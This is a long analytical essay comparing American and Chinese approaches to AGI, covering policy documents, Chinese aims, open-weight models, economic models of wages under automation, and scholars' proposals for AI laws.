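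Lu thinks the United States and China have approached AGI differently. The American "model-centric" path concentrates money and chips on a few companies' frontier models, in the hope that technical leadership will let the United States set the world's standards. This produces breakthroughs quickly but leaves little room to change course if the method stalls. China's "general-purpose infrastructure path" puts computing networks, data and opportunities to use AI first, and treats AGI as a capability to build into the economy rather than an end point. Lu thinks this path is more stable but difficult to coordinate, and that its breakthroughs are hard to predict. Lu considers neither path better, because each suits its country's institutions.

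The comparison captures a real difference in emphasis, but several of its premises are weak. Lu dates systematic American groundwork for AGI to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report. But the report predicted that general AI was decades away and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

"Infrastructure" doesn't separate the two countries well either. Lu's main evidence for the American path includes huge data centres, which are infrastructure, but also the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies frontier models to research in fields such as energy and materials. In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the American and Chinese plans, since both aim to speed up AI's development and diffusion. The clearest difference he sees is that Beijing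 gives the state a much more active role, which is close to the contrast Lu wants to get away from.

Lu also says that spreading AI through the economy reduces overall risk. It may reduce the risk of betting on the wrong method. But a country that runs its factories and public services on AI has more places where a failure could do damage, and Lu doesn't discuss this.

The claim that Chinese strategy documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI" was out of date when Lu published it in June 2026. In March, the government had submitted the *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2030, to the national legislature. The draft contains the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can also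 mean just general-purpose AI, but the draft covers general-purpose large models separately in the next sentence, and Xinhua is the state news agency. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the draft the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

Lu could still make the weaker claim that no Chinese strategy is built around AGI, and the plan supports that. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan, but AGI gets only half a sentence, with the verb "explore". The drafters reserve military language for adoption, where China is to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. A special box lists what AI should do in six areas, from science to global cooperation, without mentioning AGI. Even on computing power, the plan tells officials to study the case for ultra-large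 clusters but does not order them to build any.

Lu also does not explain how widespread use would produce AGI. CSET analysts offer a possible answer in a commentary on Chinese policy. They report that several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a machine working in the physical world keeps getting new data and can learn from it continuously. If so, putting delivery robots into commercial use would also be a way of doing AGI research. The idea is plausible, but nobody has shown that it works, and a robot that keeps repeating the same delivery may learn little from the later trips.

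### Does China seek AGI?

Analysts who disagree about China's aims often cite the same evidence, such as Xi Jinping's April 2025 Politburo session on AI. Johnson calls the session a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable goal. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes it as proof that Beijing cares about adoption. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, also cites a report that some delegates to China's 2023 legislative session had cheered for an AGI "moonshot", while most of those in 2024 thought AGI was distant and detached from economic reality. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* agrees with Rinehart that China puts long-term development first, and says American companies are the ones racing.

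Rinehart is closer to the official summary, but Johnson has a better argument than his reading of Xi. He thinks frontier research and wide use support each other in Beijing's strategy, because use brings revenue and political legitimacy while research brings independence from foreign technology. The CSET analysts likewise say that China pursues both, through several methods at once. If they are right, a policy of putting AI in every factory is not evidence for or against an interest in AGI. Johnson, however, counts almost any support for AI as part of the pursuit of AGI, and it is hard to see what Beijing could do that would prove him wrong.

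In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether people in China expect AGI within years, not decades, and are investing accordingly. The Believer cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. The Skeptic replies that this is $28 billion a year, spread across robotics, new materials and much else, and that risk-averse state banks will manage it. In a funding round that named AGI, the industry ministry asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips and listed AGI alongside the metaverse. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but they were scattered among small clusters. ChinaTalk gives the Skeptic the win, especially on government policy.

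That verdict was fair for the government, but the debate's evidence on companies is out of date. At the time, the Skeptic could say that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek, whose value was unknown. In September 2026, CNA reported that Z.ai had raised $5 billion in one round. The scattered chips are also ambiguous evidence, since they may reflect disbelief in AGI or just poor coordination between provinces.

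"China" is too big a unit for this question, and the answer changes with whose aims are at issue.

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab calls the central government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Qian suspects that when officials support embodied AI, they are thinking of robots to replace a shrinking workforce. Officials are now also interested in the dangers. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". Whoever published the warning presumably thinks such an event possible, but *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and the piece may not signal a change of policy.

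China's local governments mostly want industrial development. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026 to 2030 sets targets of more than 250 billion yuan for the core of its "intelligent economy" and more than 90 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents. Shanghai is a partial exception. Johnson cites a 2025 city notice that named embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence among the subfields of AGI.

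Several companies say they want AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing it. Z.ai plans to spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds of its $5 billion funding round on its next models and a "fully self-training system". *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has since called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, a critical path to AGI. He also warned that it creates new risks for human oversight. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea". Companies raising money have a strong incentive to say such things, so their spending is better evidence of their aims than their statements, though Z.ai's 60 percent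 also covers ordinary product development.

Scientists hold the most varied views. The five-stage plan by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and other institutions begins with an AI that carries out improvements people have designed. Next the AI chooses how to upgrade itself, and later it works out what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. An improvement counts only if it outlasts a single task and passes to the system's successors. The plan gives no dates. Many senior scientists, by contrast, expect self-improvement to require a body. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua describes language models learning from people, then agents learning from virtual worlds, and finally robots learning from the physical world. Qian points out that this theory is convenient for a country with many factories and too few chips. Silicon Valley's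 faith in automated coding is also convenient for a region with many chips and few factories.

Qian also warns against judging by vocabulary. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system in 2025 that it said had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement". By the autumn, other Chinese developers were using it freely, so the gap in vocabulary has narrowed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* attributes to Concordia's Brian Tse the view that the Chinese AI community is less concerned with self-improvement loops, but that view is now dated for the same reason.

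Different observations would settle the question for each group:

| Whose aims | What the evidence now supports | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Central government | Wide use first, with AGI as a research topic | A dated AGI programme with its own budget, or orders to pool companies' chips in one cluster |
| Local governments | Local industry and high adoption | Large subsidies for research with no product or local jobs attached |
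| Leading developers | AGI alongside a business | Accounts showing that nearly all their computing power serves customers, with little left for research |
| Scientists | AGI by several routes, at least among prominent figures | A broad, current survey in which most expect never to build it |

Outsiders could most easily observe the government's case, because a giant computing cluster is hard to hide. Companies in both countries usually keep secret how they divide computing power between research and customers.

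### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are China's most visible means of diffusion. They are no longer much worse than closed models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of Kimi K3's release in July 2026. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Williams suggests that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

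Foreign governments have helped pay for models built on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme, is built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

China's gains are less obvious. According to Ding's theory, a technology mainly benefits the country that uses it, so a Japanese factory running on DeepSeek makes Japan richer. China gains influence over technical standards. It may also gain some leverage because it could withhold the next model, but this is limited because Beijing can't take back weights that foreigners already have. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) are also unsure whether the developers can make the strategy profitable in the long run, or whether government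 support will last.

Some developers have a political reason for openness. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only feeble versions. Liu wants frontier AI to be cheap and open to all, and doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it. His fear resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentration, though Liu expects AI to be far more powerful than they do.

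*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes degrees of openness, because release is irreversible and other people can remove a model's safeguards. Before each step, developers would have to show credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the effort into defence and would worry that strict tests favour the biggest companies.

The Chinese government hasn't chosen between these positions. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi praised open source and then called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people who heard only the praise misread the speech, because Chinese law has long required both development and security without specifying which takes priority. That month, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Concordia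 AI concluded in October that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

In June, Tang Jie predicted that before the end of 2026 China would have a model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes what might follow. In one scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights, and attackers everywhere can use them, including against China. In another, ministries and trusted companies use the model to repair their systems before anyone else has it.

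The staged approach seems better for cyber risks, and it doesn't require ending open release. An American researcher quoted by CNA puts American companies several months ahead of Chinese ones. If that holds, defenders with early access to a closed American model could have months to fix the vulnerabilities they find with it before a comparable open model appears. But Chinese defenders can't count on American companies for access, which gives Beijing its own reason to stage releases. Developing and distributing a vaccine can take far longer than patching software, so a delay of a few months would do little to reduce biological risks. The case for keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of open models altogether is therefore much stronger.

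## Growth, work and income under AGI

AGI could make a country much richer and still leave many of its people worse off, because people who live on wages gain only if wages rise. American economists have built formal models of how this could happen. Chinese economists have written more about employment and social insurance, mostly with today's AI in mind.

### An economy made of tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which production requires many different tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a share Φ that rises over time. AGI arrives when Φ reaches 1. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

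With K machines, L workers, convenient units and a middling degree of complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), their formulas for output Y and the wage w reduce to:

Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

w = (Y(1 − Φ)/L)²

Suppose there are ten machines for every worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
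| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first. As machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and their work becomes more valuable because what the machines produce is plentiful. Once more than about 70 percent of tasks are automated, workers crowd into the few that remain and wages fall. When machines can do every task, a worker earns only as much as a machine, nearly 80 percent less than at the peak.

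Labour's share of income falls from the start, even while wages are rising. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, think something similar has happened in the United States. They attribute 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. A falling share is therefore poor evidence that workers are already worse off.

The example also shows how tasks that only people can do limit growth. If machines can do 70 percent of tasks, even an infinite number of machines would raise output only from 7.2 to about 11, because people still have to do the other 30 percent.

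### Korinek and Restrepo on AGI

The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but companies can build more. If they doubled the number of machines at the 70 percent stage, the wage would rise from 4.7 to 6.9. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain for people and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If machines can do everything, adding more of them doesn't raise the wage, which stays at 1.

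Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios depend on the assumption that human work has a maximum complexity, since brains are finite. If AGI arrives in 20 years, wages in their model rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while growth settles at 18 percent a year. If it arrives in five, wages collapse after about three years. In a scenario where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages start rising again around the ninth year.

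The 18 percent is much less solid than the wage collapse. It comes from a simple formula:

growth = (A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2

A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η measures how much people prefer steady consumption. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8 percent, but nobody can yet measure A for an economy with AGI. The collapse at full automation, by contrast, happens in the model however much people save.

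In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but employers won't pay them more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Output then grows with computing power, wages stop growing, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

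Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without it and live as they used to. The apparent contradiction with Korinek and Suh comes mostly from the starting point. Restrepo's formal comparison begins with an economy that has no computing power, which is like comparing the last row of the table with the first, where the wage is also 1. Workers today already benefit from a great deal of automation, so they could earn far less than they do now even if his argument holds.

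His result also gives little information about timing. He cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On those figures, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, in a world of about 8 billion people. Labour's share could stay high for a long time if replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does, but it may take far less.

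### Jones and the weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford accepts that AI will be transformative but expects growth to speed up slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that large gains will come only after the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit everything else, have been automated. With the same complementarity as in the table, an infinite supply of a task that accounts for a share s of the economy multiplies output by only 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinite free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Automating all knowledge work, about a third of GDP, would produce a one-time gain of about 50 percent.

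Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted such a model to American data. They estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in private business since 1950 would not have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks that year. In the model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. These numbers are preliminary and depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each year.

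The weak-links argument is a strong reason to doubt that AI with a few serious gaps will transform growth, but it is weaker when applied to AGI, which by definition leaves few gaps in cognitive work. The remaining constraints are physical work, legal limits and services that people want from other people. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The gap is largely because the blogger expects automation to come sooner, so part of the disagreement is about AI rather than economics.

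Korinek and Jones have since worked on a model with colleagues. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), they compare three possible versions of 2030 without saying how likely each is.

| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task (in logarithms) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
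| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The first three rows are multiplied together, so moderate differences in each produce a twentyfold gap between the modest and extreme cases. In the extreme case, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, but almost 20 percent of cognitive workers are out of work, and labour receives 45 percent of income, compared with 60 percent today. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while other workers' wages are 34 percent higher. The scarcity that slows growth also raises the pay of workers such as electricians. This result depends on the model leaving out rapid progress in robotics.

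Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and Restrepo has advised Anthropic since May 2025. These ties are a reason to check the paper's assumptions, which are stated openly.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the evidence so far

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the best-known sceptic, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only 0.55 to 0.71 percent in total over ten years, according to a survey of research on AI and inequality by Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) of Peking University. He assumed that early measures of which tasks AI could affect, and early experiments on how much it helped, were a fair guide to the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and put the gain at about 0.7 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's estimate is now dated because AI can do far more than the systems in those experiments could, and he was not estimating the effects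 of AGI.

The economic data haven't yet refuted him. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted, although people's use of it has grown quickly. Only 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment. Jason Furman judged the overall effect "small to zero", while David Autor expected effects within five to ten years. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the statistics.

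This evidence does little to show whether Acemoglu or Korinek is right. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages rise until machines can do most tasks, so both would predict a calm labour market in the early stages.

### Cai Fang's two phases

Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is unusual among Chinese economists in discussing AGI directly. In the introduction to his book *New Trends in China's Employment*, Cai (2026) divides the effects of AI into two phases. In the first, AI destroys some jobs and creates others that need more skill, so how fast people learn limits how many find new work. In the second, AI matches or surpasses people and tends to replace all human jobs. Differences in skill then stop mattering, and education no longer earns a return linked to productivity.

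Cai concludes that pay must be "decoupled" from each worker's output through welfare and redistribution. He also suggests subsidising work in services where productivity rises slowly, and preserving businesses with cultural or nostalgic value, such as bookshops. Korinek and Suh similarly find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

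Cai's argument about training is less convincing. He says investment in people remains a key tool in both phases, but if AI can replace every worker, it can replace better-trained ones too. In a June 2026 article for *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, he says job creation could eventually outpace job destruction, which fits the first phase but not the second.

The article explains well why companies may automate too much. Replacing a worker benefits the company immediately, while the benefits of creating a job come later and go largely to society. Cai wants the government to use law, subsidies and penalties to favour AI that helps workers. He also proposes longer and more frequent training, a gradual move from minimum wages towards living wages, and a basic pension for all older people that doesn't depend on past contributions. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*,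 he recommends reforming household registration, the system that ties many public benefits to a person's official place of residence.

Most of the other Chinese work on jobs is about ordinary AI rather than AGI. Li and Wang rely heavily on American task models and mention full automation only briefly. Their colleagues Yi Junjian and Zhou Zikun (2026) apply a similar framework to Chinese education and skills. Lu Yan and Gui Lincui (2025), writing in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, examine unemployment and income gaps. This focus is reasonable for a country that already has too few people with some skills and too many graduates with others, but it leaves Chinese officials with fewer models of what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

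### Who owns what the machines produce

Chinese political economists have concepts suited to the question of ownership. *人工智能时代就业结构的深刻变革与社会保障体系适应性重构* (2026), an article on jobs and social insurance, starts from Marx's "organic composition of capital", roughly spending on machines and materials relative to wages. It argues that AI raises this ratio, reducing low-skilled jobs and increasing demand for skilled workers faster than their supply grows. It proposes better social insurance, with rules that fit new kinds of employment.

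In Marx's theory only human labour creates new value, so an AGI economy without workers would produce no profit, however many goods it made. In Restrepo's model the owners of computing power receive almost all income. Ownership of the machines is the central political question in both cases, although the theories define profit differently.

Cai is more concerned with growth. He treats AI as part of the "new quality productive forces", Beijing's term for growth based on advanced technology, and wants AI to help China become a moderately developed country by 2035. Calling AI a productive force explains why a government would promote it but doesn't settle who should receive the income it generates.

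ShanghaiTech's policy note *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026) discusses ownership more directly, but mainly by describing American proposals. It reports Korinek's call to spread the ownership of capital and Jones's idea of giving every newborn a share in an index fund of large American companies. It takes its own priorities from Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson, who want "pro-worker AI" that creates new tasks for people. The note ends by rejecting "AGI worship".

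Korinek and Suh make a good case that new tasks would not protect workers' jobs from AGI. They argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it. An AI that can do all the parts could do the new job. Creating tasks for people therefore makes sense as a policy only if AI falls short of AGI, or if a society chooses not to build it.

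### What each policy assumes about AGI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that economists strongly preferred targeted remedies such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and universal basic income.

| Policy | Advocates or analysts | What has to be true of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Cai, and the experts in Karger's survey | It is distant, or people stay better at enough tasks |
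| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson | Companies can still be steered towards AI that helps workers |
| Public stakes in capital or computing | Korinek, Jones, Restrepo | It sends most income to owners |
| Slower automation | Korinek and Suh | Society can hold back technology that works |
| Universal pensions and welfare | Cai | Nothing specific, if the money doesn't come mainly from wages |

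The case for taxing capital heavily depends on how far automation has gone. While people still do important tasks, more machines raise wages, so a tax that discourages investment lowers them. After full automation, the tax no longer lowers wages, though it may still slow growth. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose a milder change, which is to end the American tax system's bias towards taxing employment heavily while subsidising investment in machines.

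Slower automation protects wages but reduces output. In the first table, a government that stopped automation at 70 percent would keep the wage at 4.7 and give up about a third of possible output. If it allowed full automation and moved 3.7 of the owners' income of 10 to workers, workers would be equally well off and owners would have 6.3 instead of 2.5. Redistribution is clearly better in theory, but in practice owners would have to accept the transfer after they had stopped needing workers. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that with AGI "we would not be missed". A strike would then be no threat, which is a good reason to establish public ownership stakes before AGI arrives.

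Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Jones's index fund would be easier to start now and useful even without AGI. But its benefits would go to American children, so a Chinese worker displaced by an American model would get nothing.

Cai's universal pension has the fewest requirements. It would help older people whether AI stalls or replaces all workers, and eligibility wouldn't depend on a career that AI might interrupt. But if wages shrink as a share of income, a government that relies on payroll contributions will run short of money just as more people need support, so it would have to tax capital or own some of it.

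## Laws proposed by scholars

Legal scholars in both countries have proposed rules that might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Most of the Americans argue for a particular legal instrument, while three Chinese groups have drafted whole statutes.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and its own tests suggest that the model could help attackers break into the computers that run hospitals and power grids, but don't show how much. Each proposal would treat this developer differently.

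### American proposals

Licensing would require developers to get permission first. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors, including Anton Korinek and Miles Brundage, presents licences as one way to enforce safety standards. They reason that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. A regulator could refuse the licence, or limit the model to hospitals and power companies until they had repaired their systems.

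Dean Ball (2025) argues against a single government regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He expects lawyers, doctors and media companies to lobby such a regulator for rules that protect their work from AI. He also points out that Congress underfunds even agencies it supports, such as the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Lobbying is less of a worry if the licence covers only dangers like cyberattacks, but underfunding would still be a problem because an agency without enough experts would approve nearly everything or hold up harmless models for months.

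Any such law has to define which models it covers, and many proposals use the amount of computation in training. A common estimate is

C = 6ND,

where N is again the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ that President Biden's rescinded order used as its threshold. The main attraction is that a developer can work out C before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

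Training compute is a poor measure of danger. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400 percent more efficient each year. Taken literally, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model a year later with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and escape the rules. He adds that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler responded to this kind of criticism in 2024, arguing that compute should serve only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. This is a sensible use of compute if regulators keep adjusting the threshold.

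A disclosure law would make the developer publish its safety plan and test results and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has similar requirements, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Governments can't write good rules about dangers they don't know of, and even sceptics of AGI such as Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence. But disclosure alone wouldn't stop the developer in the example from publishing a frank account of the danger and releasing the model the same day. Publishing too much detail could also help attackers, so the developer would have to give some of the report to the government privately.

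Liability gives an AI developer a reason to be careful without officials telling it how. If attackers used its model to shut down a hospital, for example, the hospital could sue the developer. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of $500 billion in damage, the expected harm is $5 billion, but a developer worth $50 billion can expect to pay at most $0.5 billion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes to make up the difference with punitive damages in smaller cases that show a developer was running a risk too large to insure.

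Ball thinks liability is the wrong way to deal with customers' misuse. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used its lines, and AI has even more uses than the telephone. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. He cites Manus, a Chinese start-up's agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American victim would find Anthropic the easiest target, even if it was barely to blame. And only about half of the compensation in such cases reaches the victims. These are good arguments against making developers pay for every misuse. They are weaker in the example, because the developer's own tests had revealed this particular risk.

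An outside audit would put someone other than the developer in charge of the tests. METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn when given access, but also that a company can withhold the most important data from the public when the law gives outsiders no rights. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation in 2022 and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold developers to account. Much depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what happens after a bad result, since a developer that faces no consequences can still release the model.

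Ball's own proposal combines audits with protection from lawsuits. It draws on the "regulatory markets" of Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic:

1. A government commission licenses several competing private regulators.
2. A developer may choose one, meet its standards and accept a yearly audit.
3. In return, victims can't sue the developer for injuries or losses that its customers cause by misusing its models.
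4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. If a private regulator is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection.

The last rule gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax regulator. In the example, the regulator might demand stronger safeguards before it certified the developer. If attackers still got through, the hospital would bear its losses unless it could show something like recklessness. Ball accepts that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

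Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent for Ball's scheme. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Ball's commission could punish a lax regulator only by punishing all its clients, so it might not dare to act against one that covered half the industry. The scheme is also voluntary, and a reckless company with few assets has little reason to join because it has little to fear from lawsuits. Competing regulators would probably learn faster than a government agency, as Ball argues, but his scheme looks safer as an addition to compulsory testing than as a substitute for it.

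### The Chinese expert drafts

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences leads the oldest of the three drafting projects. The project has government funding (University of Cologne, *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law*, 2024), but its Model Law is not a government text. The group published version 1.0 in August 2023 and version 3.0 in June 2025.

*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), in DigiChina's English translation, relies mainly on a "negative list" of higher-risk products and services, which a national AI office would write and update. A developer would need a permit before beginning research on anything on the list. It would have to be a company established in mainland China, have a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it has emergency plans and staff who can supervise the system. The office would have 45 days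 to decide and could take another 10. A developer that worked without a permit would risk a fine of up to 4 percent of its yearly revenue. Products and services not on the list would only need to be registered, within 10 working days of launch.

The draft would also require developers to follow core socialist values. The office would therefore have to police political content as well as dangerous models, and the political work could easily displace the safety work.

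Later versions of the model law are friendlier to industry. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* that version 2.0 added tax benefits for companies that invest in safety. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues keep the negative list but add incentives for open-source work, protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" from some liability for generative AI. Wang, Zhu and their three co-authors are also listed among the drafters of version 3.0, so they are well informed but not neutral.

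Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the second group, which also included an engineer from CAICT. The group's draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), places extra duties on "critical AI" but has no negative list. These duties include a yearly risk assessment, an emergency plan and a named person responsible for safety.

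| | Academy of Social Sciences, version 1.0 (2023) | Group led from the University of Political Science and Law (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new national AI office | Existing ministries, with a mechanism to coordinate them |
| Higher-risk AI | Whatever the office puts on the negative list | AI in critical information infrastructure; AI that greatly affects life, freedom or dignity; foundation models above a certain size and scale of use |
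| Permission | Needed before research or release | Needed only if another law requires it |
| Open source | No exemption | Free and open-source AI is outside the law |
| Liability | A developer or provider that breaks its duties pays for the damage unless it proves it wasn't at fault | The same presumption of fault for providers of critical AI; other providers pay if they failed in their duties |
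| Highly capable AI | Makers of foundation models need a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders | Makers of AGI must use value alignment and report regular safety assessments |

(Foundation models are large general models that other products build on.)

Under the Academy's law, the developer in the example would have needed a permit long before release if the office had put models with hacking skills on its list. Otherwise, the developer could have released the model and registered afterwards.

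Zhang's draft would most likely cover the model because of its size, since a model that can attack a power grid isn't necessarily used in one. A company would have seven working days to register after regulators tell it that its AI is critical, so registration could easily come after the release. The most useful rule here would let victims claim punitive damages if the developer knew of significant safety risks and failed to act.

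A developer that released the model as free, open-source software would be exempt from all of this. The exemption may matter more now than it did in March 2024, because most leading Chinese models are now open-weight. The draft doesn't define "open-source", so their developers would almost certainly claim the exemption.

The draft's article on AGI is less bold than it sounds, because the draft defines *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. CSET's English version of the article translates the term as "AGI", but a good chatbot arguably meets the definition. If so, the article places a modest duty on everyone who builds a large model, whereas under a narrower reading it applied only to systems that nobody had built.

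The third group, at Nanjing University, published its "AI Basic Law" in April 2026. It runs to 13 pages, while the other two proposals are about 30 pages each, according to AI Safety in China. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants four parallel laws: this general one and separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. Zhang Linghan (2024), from the rival group, had also argued for a law of general provisions that lawmakers could build on gradually, in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?").

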